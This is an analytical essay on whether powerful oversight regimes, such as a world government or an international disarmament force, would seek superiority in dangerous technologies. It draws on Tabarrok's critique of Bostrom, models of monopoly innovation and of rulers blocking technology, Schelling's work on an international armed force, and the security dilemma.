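# Do powerful oversight regimes seek technological superiority over potential rivals, and how could that be tested?

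## The claim that overseers come to want the most dangerous technology

Governments and international bodies restrict technologies that could kill on a large scale, such as nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. An oversight regime is a government, agency or treaty body with authority to monitor and restrict such a technology and some power to enforce its decisions. Some writers hold that a regime strong enough to do this well would come to want the technology for itself, so that nobody could use it to displace the regime. If so, strengthening the regime would add to the danger it exists to prevent.

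Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, argued in 2022 that overseers come to seek technological superiority over potential rivals in dangerous capabilities. He was responding to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Dangerous capabilities are technologies that could cause mass harm or coerce whole states, whoever holds them. Technological superiority means a lead so large that no rival could use such a capability to resist or replace the holder.

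### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

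The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have very mixed motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom sees little hope of changing these motives or of halting invention in general, so he turns to the first two features, which are gaps in government.

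Preventive policing would close the lower gap. It means watching people closely enough to intercept anybody who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates it with a device that everyone wears around the neck, with software interpreting its video and audio in real time. Global governance would close the upper gap by compelling states to cooperate even where they have strong reasons to defect. For example, if a change in technology made a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, a global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. Bostrom mentions in a single sentence that the institution could instead keep a nuclear arsenal of its own "as a buffer against any breakout attempt". A breakout is a secret or sudden move by a policed party to acquire a forbidden capability.

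*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) outlines the general form of such a regime. It defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom wrote that an agency that gained a decisive lead in some technology could use it to stop others from catching up. He also warned against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy and tend to expand its own powers.

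### Tabarrok's argument, step by step

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, first defends fast and broad invention, on the ground that it produces antidotes as well as dangers. The essay then turns to the overseer. Tabarrok sets aside the obvious costs to liberty and contends that Bostrom's remedies would probably fail on their own terms, by raising the risk of catastrophe. The part of the reasoning that deals with weapons runs as follows:

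1. An overseer can prevent dangerous inventions only while it stays in power.
2. To stay in power it needs a technological lead over everyone it governs.
3. It can keep that lead by suppression, which means holding others back, or by advancing itself.
4. Suppression may not be enough, so it also advances.
5. The technologies that add most to control and deterrence are destructive ones, so the overseer goes looking for black balls.

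Tabarrok defends the first step with an idea from AI theory called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final aims tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because survival and power help with almost anything. By this reasoning, a regime loyal to its mandate and a regime captured by a faction would both try to stay in power. The loyal one might try even harder, since any lapse in its control could let through an invention that leads to the loss of billions of future lives.

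A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, objected that the period of danger may pass, and that a properly designed overseer would not confuse its own survival with the general good. Tabarrok answered that this helps only if somebody has a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom describes none. That is a fair answer, but it limits this step of the argument to overseers whose job has no set end and whom nobody can dismiss, which excludes an agency whose budget a parliament votes on each year.

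The second step is mostly assumption. Tabarrok states without argument that the state will try to keep its technology "as high as possible relative to their constituents". But governments also hold authority through legitimacy, money and habit. Tabarrok himself says that feudal dynasties in Europe stayed stable for centuries because cultural, religious and family norms tied the great landholders to them, an explanation that doesn't involve a technological lead. An overseer may also not need the largest possible lead. Bostrom's buffer only has to be big enough to defeat a breakout, and it is unclear what the overseer gains from more weapons beyond that point.

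Tabarrok says more about why a regime would suppress technology. When merchants and industrialists grew rich, they demanded political influence. He treats influence as zero-sum, so whatever they gained, the old guard had to lose. A regime that cannot risk usurpation would therefore use its safety powers against any invention that might shift the balance of power, whether or not the invention was dangerous. He adds that states have enforced stagnation several times in history, though he names no further cases.

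The fourth step, from suppression to advance, rests on one sentence saying that stagnation "alone may not be sufficient". That may be true, but a regime that had frozen everyone else's research would already have its lead, and its own laboratories would then be the most likely source of the next dangerous discovery. Bostrom describes how such a discovery could spread in a thought experiment where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The government bans the relevant physics outside its own secure facilities, but careless or disgruntled employees there leak the secret, and spies carry it abroad. An overseer that fears losing control therefore has a reason not to do the research. Whether that reason outweighs the benefit of a larger lead depends on how well the suppression holds and how easily secrets leak, and the essay examines neither.

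Tabarrok supports the last step of the argument with two items from Bostrom's text, the nuclear buffer and the AI that reads the surveillance feeds, and calls both basic requirements of the regime. Real-time monitoring of everyone on Earth would need something like that AI, but the nuclear buffer is optional, since Bostrom offers it as an alternative to dismantling every weapon. In both cases, the founders give the regime a known technology for a stated purpose. This is very different from a regime "searching the urn specifically for black balls", which Tabarrok concludes from the milder premise that the state "may benefit" from new technology.

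The term "black ball" also covers technologies that an overseer would value very differently. Bostrom's cheap bomb would be the worst discovery for an overseer, because any opponent with a battery and a pane of glass could then build one. An overseer bent on staying in power would want weapons that are expensive, hard to copy, and most effective for whoever already has the most resources. Tabarrok's list of likely targets (biological and nuclear weapons, AI, killer drones, geoengineering) includes both easily copied and hard-to-copy technologies. The argument is more plausible for large missile forces than for pathogens that a small laboratory could reproduce, and it would be better stated as a claim about weapons that favour whoever already holds authority.

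### What Bostrom recommended, and what he left out

The first commenters mostly disputed Tabarrok's reading of Bostrom. One, Zach, wrote that Bostrom analyses a surveillance regime without recommending it, calls mass surveillance necessary only for particular kinds of black ball, and would agree about the dangers of totalitarianism. Tabarrok conceded that some of his language was sloppy but stood by his main point. Bostrom writes in his summary of policy implications that a general capacity to deal with the worst inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Tabarrok took this as a recommendation for anyone who counts only existential risk, and he meant to contest it in terms of existential risk.

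The paper gives some support to both readings. Bostrom concludes that there is a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he declines to judge the overall balance. Tabarrok's essay often drops that qualification. But the disagreement over what Bostrom recommends has little bearing on the claim about weapons, which concerns how powerful overseers would behave.

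Bostrom's own list of downsides is more relevant, but it doesn't include an overseer developing new weapons to keep its position. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure: if a harmful ideology or an interest group captured it, it might never allow experiments with anything better. It might also seem less legitimate than a national government and suffer more from bureaucratic decay. In a footnote, he grants that his remedies could in theory make the world more vulnerable, for instance if leaders with surveillance powers were more likely to make foolish decisions about risky technology.

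Bostrom says almost nothing further about downsides, on the ground that they are already well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected that anyone who looks for unappreciated benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for unappreciated harms. Tabarrok's claim may be one such harm. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes another, that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims and so enlarges the small group who would destroy civilisation if they could. He takes the effect from a novel and offers it as a scenario to analyse. If it is real, it would also strengthen Tabarrok's case, because an overseer that creates enemies has more reason to fear breakouts.

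Tabarrok's argument concerns a global surveillance state, so it applies less directly to the overseers that exist. For more modest bodies, he claims only that an interest group might capture them, and that they might then enforce exclusive ownership of a powerful technology, or sponsor its development, to dominate rivals. He also accepts that agreement and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons technology, and that moderate international policing might do some good.

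### One kind of conduct, four motives

Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that the overseer had an incentive to develop the weapon, not that it would do so. Cost, law, incapacity or fear of an accident can prevent development, and the officials who would gain may not be the ones who decide. Many governments might feel safer with nuclear weapons, yet Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states in 2019, a number kept low partly by treaties and efforts against proliferation.

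The inference is no safer in the other direction, since an overseer may build what it polices for reasons unrelated to its own survival. Suppose that a health-security agency bans a class of engineered viruses, and that its own laboratory makes some of them. Four motives could each account for the laboratory:

- The displacement motive: the agency's leaders want a capability that no challenger could overcome, so that nobody can take their authority. Displacement covers loss of authority to a rival state, a domestic challenger or a successor institution, and this is the motive in Tabarrok's argument.
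- The rivalry motive: a hostile state already has such a virus, or is close to having one.
- The knowledge motive: the agency's scientists cannot recognise the virus or test a vaccine against it unless they have studied it.
- The bureaucratic motive: the laboratory has staff, contractors and a budget, and they gain from continuing whatever the threat.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how hard it can be to tell these motives apart. Many of its scientists justified their part in it by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, as Bostrom recounts, but they went on working after Germany's defeat. Rivalry with Germany therefore can't explain the project's last months. The continuing war with Japan may have kept them working, as may the momentum of a large organisation close to finishing the bomb. The work was also attractive in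 itself. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" of nuclear weapons, which he called irresistible to anyone who comes to them as a scientist. This attraction is closest to the bureaucratic motive, since it keeps laboratories working whether or not anybody threatens the regime.

Tabarrok's later writing relies on a different motive from the one in his first essay. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) uses nuclear technology as the precedent for how he expects governments to treat AI. Governments regulated nuclear technology strictly and cracked down on civilian use while racing one another to build the weapons. These overseers certainly had the technology they policed, but he attributes this to military competition between states. The world state in the 2022 essay would have no other state to race against. Evidence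 that governments arm against each other therefore does little to show that an overseer without rivals would arm against challengers who have yet to appear.

The later essay also describes government differently, as the combined actions of thousands of people who each pursue their own welfare and are only loosely aligned. The 2022 argument works best for a regime that acts as a single agent bent on survival. The later description fits the bureaucratic motive better, because it allows a weapons programme to grow even if no one at the top has decided that the regime's position depends on it.

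Two comments on Tabarrok's 2024 essay bear on what would count as evidence. David Mathers pointed out that "amount of government" is not a single quantity, because a state can leave AI companies almost unregulated and still spend heavily on military AI, or restrict the companies while its armed forces do little. Finding both regulation and weapons work under one government therefore does not show that the regulation led to the weapons work. On the forum LessWrong, another reader asked which regulations were likely to be good, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, replied with a range of proposals. The most far-reaching would confine research on artificial general intelligence to one United Nations project, with a diverse group of nations able to see inside it and vote on each major training run. Such a body would hold the most advanced technology of its kind from the start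 because its founders had decided that it should.

Rivalry and fear of displacement are the hardest two motives to tell apart, because a rival state with a better weapon could also replace the regime. An overseer driven by rivalry is responding to a competitor that has the weapon or is close to having it, so the motive should weaken when that competitor gives up. If the overseer fears displacement, it would keep developing the weapon even without such a competitor.

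## When a ruler gains by developing a technology and when by suppressing it

An overseer that fears displacement can also suppress a weapon instead of developing it. Economists have long studied a similar choice, whether a monopolist will invest in a technology that could end its monopoly, and scholars later applied the same reasoning to rulers. These models are useful here because they separate the conditions that push an incumbent (whoever now holds authority) towards development from those that push it towards suppression, although nobody designed them for weapons or inspectorates.

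### Monopolists and challengers

A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn if it invested in research, minus the profit it would earn if it did not. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the field, starts from this definition and traces the debate to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that large firms provide a more stable base for research and that perfect competition is not necessarily the best setting for it. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist can have less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm. He compared a monopolist that nobody could challenge with a firm in a competitive industry, assuming that either could invent a cheaper way to make the same product and hold a perfect and permanent patent on it. The monopolist would give up the profit it already earns from the old method, while the competitive firm has no such profit to lose and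 so gains more from the same invention. Under this replacement effect, an incumbent has less incentive to innovate when the innovation would displace something it already benefits from.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist would charge 80, sell 20 units and earn 400. If a new process cut the cost to 40, the monopolist would charge 70, sell 30 units and earn 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention would be 60 and firms would earn no profit. An inventor there could charge just under 60, sell about 40 units and earn about 800, all of it new profit.

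In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery let an outsider compete for the patent. In their model, whoever spends most on research wins it with certainty, as in an auction. The monopolist now has to compare keeping its monopoly with losing it. With the figures above, an entrant that won the patent would undercut the monopolist and leave it with nothing. The patent is therefore worth 900 to the monopolist and only 800 to the entrant, and the monopolist wins the bidding. More generally, the monopolist will pay up to its monopoly profit minus whatever it would earn after entry, while the entrant will pay up to its own profit after entry. The monopolist outbids the entrant whenever

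monopoly profit > incumbent's profit after entry + entrant's profit after entry.

This usually holds, because competition lowers prices and so shifts some of the profit to buyers. The monopolist may not want to use the technology it has bought. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that the result allows for "shelving", in which a firm patents a technology and then neither uses nor licenses it. An overseer could likewise develop a weapon and never deploy it, so the lack of deployment is not evidence against a displacement motive.

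Gilbert and Newbery's result is the closest economic result to Tabarrok's claim, but it depends on how good the invention is. Arrow called an invention "drastic" if it is so much better that the old technology no longer limits what the inventor can charge. Suppose the new process cuts the cost to 10 instead of 40. The best price for its owner is then 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so the old monopolist and the newcomer would each earn 2,025 from owning it and would bid the same amount. A weapon that made its holder supreme would resemble a drastic invention, so the incumbent would have no special reason to outspend its challenger on it.

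Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent may spend less on research than the challenger. In her model, research spending buys only a chance of discovery, which could come at any time. The incumbent earns its old profits until somebody succeeds, so speeding up its own research would only end them sooner, while the challenger has no old profits to protect. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, Reinganum concluded that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. This result is clearest for drastic inventions. But when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, Gilbert finds it easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

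A ruler's incentive to develop a technology also depends on whether a lead lasts. In Reinganum's model, past research gives a firm no advantage, so neither firm can pull ahead. Gilbert also describes races in which discovery is certain once a firm has done enough research. A firm far enough ahead can then guarantee victory, so its rivals may as well drop out and it has no need to speed up. An overseer in that position would want to keep its lead but would have little reason to widen it. If discovery is uncertain and past research still helps, the leader may even reduce its effort. In some of Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations, which Gilbert reviews, the follower spends more to catch up while the leader relies on what it already knows.

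According to Etro's *Innovation by Leaders*, the replacement effect disappears if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit itself to a research programme in advance. The incumbent then has more incentive to invest than any outsider. The intuition is that some outsider will soon make the discovery anyway, so the incumbent can't preserve its old profits by holding back. Etro's model fits an overseer with little control over who does the research, while Arrow's model, in which nobody can challenge the monopolist, fits one with complete control.

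### Rulers who block new technology

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) extended the replacement effect to politics. They asked why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories in the nineteenth century, even though industry would have given them more to tax. They argue that growth benefits a ruler who stays in power, but new technology can make the ruler easier to remove.

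In each period of the model, the ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α (a number greater than 1) and costs nothing to introduce. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace the ruler, and decide whether to do so. A new ruler always adopts the technology. Whoever is in power at the end of the period collects the taxes.

The cost of replacing the ruler is random. Measured as a share of output, it averages μ if the ruler has adopted the technology and γμ if the ruler has refused it, and it can fall anywhere from ½ below that average to ½ above it. A high μ means the ruler is well entrenched and faces little political competition. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that γ is at least 1, so refusing the technology never makes the ruler easier to remove on average. A high γ means adoption would remove much of the ruler's protection.

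Citizens remove a ruler who has adopted the technology only if the cost of doing so is negative, meaning that they would do better under somebody else. They remove a ruler who has refused it if the cost is less than α − 1, their gain when a successor adopts it. Refusal therefore gives citizens a reason to remove the ruler, but it also makes removal harder. The ruler survives with probability ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing, with both probabilities bounded between 0 and 1.

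Since adoption multiplies the value of staying in power by α, the ruler adopts when

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

As long as neither probability has reached its limit, this means that the ruler blocks the technology when

γ > α + (3/2)(α − 1)/μ.

The table applies these conditions to an invention that raises output by 5 per cent (α = 1.05) and a ruler whose protection is twice as strong without the invention (γ = 2). The figures are illustrative and do not come from Acemoglu and Robinson.

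| Ruler's position | μ | Chance of survival if the ruler adopts | Chance of survival if the ruler refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over challengers | 0 | 50% | 45% | Adopts |
| Partly entrenched | 0.25 | 75% | 95% | Blocks |
| Fully entrenched | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage has no protection to lose, and blocking the technology would only annoy the citizens. A fully entrenched ruler can't lose power either way, and so allows the technology for the extra output. With these figures, the ruler blocks it when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.45. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that elites block change only when political competition is limited but their power is still threatened.

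The model takes μ as given, but rulers can try to change it. In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, Acemoglu (2025) describes how a group that benefits from existing institutions can use its power to maintain them and to shift more resources to itself. A regime that began in the middle of the range of μ might in time become secure enough to stop blocking the technology.

Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why new technology might weaken a ruler. It may enrich challengers, as industry enriched the middle class. Rulers may also have come to power because they suited the old conditions, and may not suit the new ones. The reason that applies best to an oversight regime is that economic change can make threats harder to predict. A ruler with a limited army knows from experience which regions are likely to rebel, and concentrates troops there. After a large economic change, the danger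 could come from anywhere, so the ruler has to spread the same troops thinly. An inspectorate that knows which laboratories and suppliers to watch would have the same problem if a new production method made that knowledge obsolete. It would then have a reason to suppress the method even if the method were harmless in itself.

In an extension of the model, the ruler also gets a benefit from holding power, such as income from feudal estates, that doesn't grow with technology. The larger this benefit is, the more likely the ruler is to block new technology. Tabarrok's loyal overseer believes that billions of future lives depend on its staying in office, so it would value office enormously. In this model, that would make it more likely to block any technology that threatens its position.

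Foreign threats, by contrast, give rulers a reason to adopt new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson add to their model a neighbour that may invade and is more likely to win if the ruler's country has fallen behind. Blocking the technology then protects the ruler at home but raises the risk of defeat by the neighbour. They suggest this is why Russia's rulers came to support industrialisation after losing the Crimean War, and why Japan's did so under pressure from the United States and the European powers. In Philip Hoffman's tournament model of European warfare, rulers constantly face this sort of pressure.

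Under the equation for this case, even the gravest threat multiplies the ruler's case for adoption by no more than α. In the example above, such a threat only slightly narrows the range in which the ruler blocks the technology, to between about 0.11 and 0.41. The effect is small because the model treats military strength as a by-product of output, and a 5 per cent gain in output does little to change the odds of invasion. A new weapon could change them far more. But a world government would have no foreign invader to fear, so the regime that worries Tabarrok would not face this pressure to innovate.

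The technology in the model also spreads through the whole economy, and the ruler can only permit or forbid it. A weapon that only the ruler controls would make the ruler harder to remove. This corresponds to a γ below 1, which Acemoglu and Robinson rule out by assumption, and the ruler would then always adopt the technology. The same fear of displacement could therefore lead a regime to suppress technologies that strengthen its subjects and develop those that strengthen only itself.

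Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Clive Trebilcock, who found that the early nineteenth-century Prussian state was attracted only to industrial development "with military utility" and was hostile to major innovations in industry or transport. This is weak evidence of a displacement motive, because Prussia had powerful neighbours, and rivalry with them would explain its interest in military industry at least as well. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say that firmer conclusions would need statistical tests.

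### Illustration: the threshold for developing a weapon

None of these models includes the possibility that research ends in disaster, which is the main reason to police a dangerous technology. A simple calculation can add it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a regime values its authority at 100, or at 30 once a rival has acquired a certain weapon. If the regime doesn't develop the weapon, the rival acquires it with probability q. Developing it uses resources worth k and removes the risk of displacement, but carries a probability c of a catastrophe that leaves the regime with nothing.

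On average, abstaining is worth 100 − 70q and developing is worth 100 − 100c − k. The regime therefore develops the weapon when

100c + k < 70q.

The left side is the full cost of the programme, including the risk of an accident, and the right side is what the regime expects to lose by abstaining. The regime will accept a full cost of up to 7 if q is 0.1, but only up to 1.4 if q is 0.02. For a programme with k = 1, it would therefore tolerate an accident risk of almost 6 per cent in the first case and less than 0.4 per cent in the second.

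Effective suppression weakens the incentive to develop because it lowers q. Suppose that good policing cuts q from 0.1 to 0.02. This is worth 5.6 to a regime that would otherwise have abstained, and a weapon can then save the regime at most another 1.4. A programme with a full cost of 3 would have been worthwhile before the policing but not after it.

This matters for the fourth step of Tabarrok's argument, where the regime develops weapons because suppression may not be enough. Imperfect suppression leaves some incentive to develop them, but in this example it is only a fifth of the original incentive. Even if the programme were free, an accident risk of 1.4 per cent would be enough to rule it out. Leaks make development even less attractive. A 3 per cent chance of the rival stealing the finished weapon would by itself give the regime an expected loss of about 2.1, which is more than the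 entire risk it was trying to remove.

So far the regime has counted only its own losses. Suppose that a catastrophe would also cause everyone else a loss of 10,000 on the same scale, and that a programme has an accident risk of 1 per cent and k = 1. For a regime that ignores other people, the full cost is 2, so it goes ahead at q = 0.1. Counting the harm to others raises the full cost to 102, and a regime that cared about them would not run that risk merely to stay in office.

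A caring regime, however, would also have to consider what the rival might do with the weapon. If a rival that acquired it had a 20 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe, abstaining at q = 0.1 would expose everyone else to an expected loss of 200. Developing the weapon would again be the better choice, provided that this stopped the rival from getting it. At q = 0.02 the expected loss is only 40, and the regime should abstain. Tabarrok's suggestion that a loyal overseer might try harder than a selfish one to keep its lead is therefore right in some conditions. It fails when suppression works well, or when the overseer's weapon would protect its authority without preventing the rival from building one too.

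A regime can't observe q because it sees only the attempts it catches. A year in which it catches none could mean that the policing works or that rivals have learned to hide. Suppose q is really 0.02, but the regime thinks 0.1 is equally likely. If it acts on the average of the two, 0.06, it will accept a full cost of up to 4.2, so it will go ahead with the programme that costs 3 even though suppression has succeeded. If it plans for the worst case, 0.1, it will accept a full cost of up to 7, the same as with no policing.

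Suppressing a technology reduces the regime's incentive to develop it only as far as the regime can tell that suppression is working. Inspection therefore has value beyond catching offenders. If the regime in this example could learn the true figure before deciding, half the time it would find that it could abandon the programme and save 1.6, so the information is worth 0.8 to it on average.

The calculation leaves out preventive action, in which a regime uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It also treats q as fixed, although a rival that learned of the regime's programme might speed up its own.

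### Where the analogy between firms and governments fails

Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist has to invent first because the patent office will give the exclusive right to whoever does. An oversight regime is more like the patent office, in that it can keep a technology out of everyone's hands without inventing anything if its prohibitions work. If they don't, inventing first won't give it exclusive possession, because a rival can ignore the ban and develop the technology too. Gilbert and Newbery's result requires a patent that gives perfect protection, no other way into the market, and a single incumbent. When several similar firms share the market, a newcomer may outbid any one of them for a small improvement, so the result would apply poorly to a treaty body in which several great powers share authority.

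Firms can also make deals. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that nobody could transfer a patent afterwards. If the parties can sell patents, preemptive patenting never occurs, because entrants that are better at research win the race and can then sell to the incumbent. Rulers can't rely on a similar deal. As Acemoglu and Robinson argue, nobody can credibly promise to compensate a ruler for giving up power, because the ruler would then have no power to enforce the promise. On this point the analogy understates the displacement motive, since a ruler has more reason than a firm to prevent a takeover by any means.

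Authority also differs from a monopoly in that competition doesn't obviously reduce its total value. A monopoly is worth more than a shared market because competition passes some of the profit to buyers. In the illustration above, the regime would spend up to 70 to avoid displacement. If power is zero-sum, as Tabarrok assumes of political influence, the rival would gain exactly 70 and would spend just as much on the weapon. The regime has a reason to outspend the rival only if displacement would destroy something of value, for instance through civil war or a divided command. A rival that expected to get more out of power than the present holder does would outspend the regime.

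The ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model taxes whatever the new technology produces, so even a fairly secure ruler may accept some risk to have it. An inspectorate on a fixed budget gains nothing from extra output. If it cares only about its survival, and those who can dismiss it judge it as citizens judge a ruler, it would block the technology whenever μ lay between 0.05 and 0.5, using the same figures as before. The ruler would block it only between 0.08 and 0.45. A narrow agency may therefore be more inclined to suppress new technology than a government that also runs an economy.

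## When an enforcement body needs better weapons than the states it polices

So far this report has treated the regime's opponent as a rival who might acquire a single weapon. An international body that enforced disarmament would face states, with factories and engineers that could rebuild an arsenal. If a state began rebuilding, the body would have to stop it, and might need better weapons than any state could produce in the time available. Its officials would therefore have a reason to seek superiority even if they didn't care about keeping their posts.

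### Arming an international force

The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of nuclear deterrence theory, asked in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) how an international military authority would deal with the industrial powers in a disarmed world. He did not expect to find an ideal strategy for such an authority, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had struggled to devise one in the world they knew. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), an article from a study for the American disarmament agency, takes up Schelling's point that any force that was more than ceremonial would need a strategy. Governments would then care a great deal about who chose it.

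The force's needs depend on how quickly a state could rearm. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, proposed that analysts ask how many weapons a country could produce and how soon, rather than whether it has the bomb. The United States took about five years to build two. India, which has already made some, might need a few weeks or less. Schelling also doubted that inspectors could rule out a hidden stock, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. With five years' warning, an enforcer could raise an ordinary army and occupy the offender's laboratories. With a few weeks' warning, it would need forces ready to act at once, and it might want nuclear weapons in case those forces arrived too late.

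The case for giving an enforcement body nuclear weapons rests on what could happen if nobody had any. Schelling expected former nuclear powers to keep plans for rapid rearmament, so that any war could set off a race to rebuild. The first to finish might bomb its enemies' nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless they let its saboteurs in. If an enforcement body already had a few dozen nuclear weapons that could survive any first strike, a state would gain much less by building its first two or three. Bostrom's buffer makes most sense in this role. The weapons would have to be secure, but they wouldn't need to be more advanced than anybody else's.

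An arsenal would do little about smaller violations. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, Schelling asked whether a world policing authority would have the same troubles as the nuclear powers of the day. Its threat of massive retaliation might not be credible, and a surprise attack might destroy its forces. Its members might also fail to agree on a terrible response to a minor breach. If the authority could respond to a hidden workshop only by destroying a city, it would probably do nothing, and a more powerful bomb would not help. Inspectors with a right of entry, and troops to protect them, would be more useful.

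The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, replied to Schelling's 2009 essay that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. It added that the world would never have disarmed unless relations between those two had improved. If the first point is right, the enforcer has far fewer states to worry about. The second point is less reassuring, because relations could worsen again after disarmament.

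*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* concludes that the force in the American disarmament proposal of 1962 would have to be too strong for any state to challenge. It rejects a suggestion from some readers of the manuscript that states might keep their arms factories and patents and use them only as agents of the world body. Under that arrangement, it argues, a state could cripple the force by withholding supplies. The article's conclusion is close to the second step of Tabarrok's argument, that an overseer needs a lead over everyone it governs, but here the need comes from the task the founders set for the force.

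A force that no state could challenge would be hard for anyone to restrain. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, Schelling left open the question of who should command it, but mentioned that a distrustful political authority might even copy the Roman senate, which had generals command on alternate days during Hannibal's invasion. The lawyer Louis Sohn proposed a committee of five or seven commanders, preferably from small nations. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* points out that he had no evidence a committee could command effectively. It favors another of Schelling's ideas, stationing the force inside the larger industrial countries. This would be a check on a renegade commander, because host governments might be able to seize parts of the force, but it would also tempt a renegade host government to seize them.

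Political scientist Daniel Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* describes the American union from 1787 to 1861 as a middle way between anarchy and a single ruler. It draws on a republican theory of security that treats both despotism at home and attack from abroad as threats. The states kept their own militias, so the central government lacked the overwhelming superiority it would have needed to be unchallengeable. This safeguard against despotism also left states able to go to war against the union, as several did in 1861.

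### How a lead alarms other states

A state that arms for its own protection usually makes other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

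Jervis compares disarmament to Rousseau's Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, which they all prefer, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each will cooperate if he trusts the others to. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by exploiting the other's cooperation, so trust is not enough to make them cooperate.

In a Stag Hunt, the trust a state needs before disarming depends on how bad it would be to disarm alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values joint disarmament at 4, arming alone at 3, an arms race at 2 and disarming alone at 1. It should disarm if it thinks the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If disarming alone would lead to conquest, valued at −10, that threshold rises to about 92 per cent. Jervis considers this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security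 dilemma.

If an enforcer came to the aid of victims, states would lose less from misplaced trust and could disarm with less certainty about one another. But according to Jervis, a state that is secure because it is more powerful than most others is in a position to exploit them, so they acquire more arms. Security from geography or strong defences threatens nobody. An enforcer with superior offensive weapons could therefore ease the security dilemma among the states it polices but create a new one between them and itself.

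Jervis also describes how growing power brings new commitments, which require more power. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new area to guard in order to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. An enforcer might likewise build a weapon to protect its inspectors, then need more forces to protect the weapon's laboratories and suppliers. The enforcer's demands could grow this way even if nobody was trying to replace it.

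The enforcer's lead might not last either. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the American president's science advisory committee, wrote the foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of Daedalus. He recalled that over his roughly fifteen years of defence work, Soviet developments had matched each American advance, leaving both countries with more destructive weapons and no defence against them. Disarmed states would take longer to catch up than the Soviet Union did, but they would also learn from an enforcer's new weapon what was possible.

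### Promises that a stronger enforcer cannot make

Other states might accept an enforcer's lead if the enforcer could promise never to abuse it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why such a promise may fail. Even states that know each other's strength and aims can go to war if one is about to become much stronger. The rising state can't bind itself to be generous later, so the other may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

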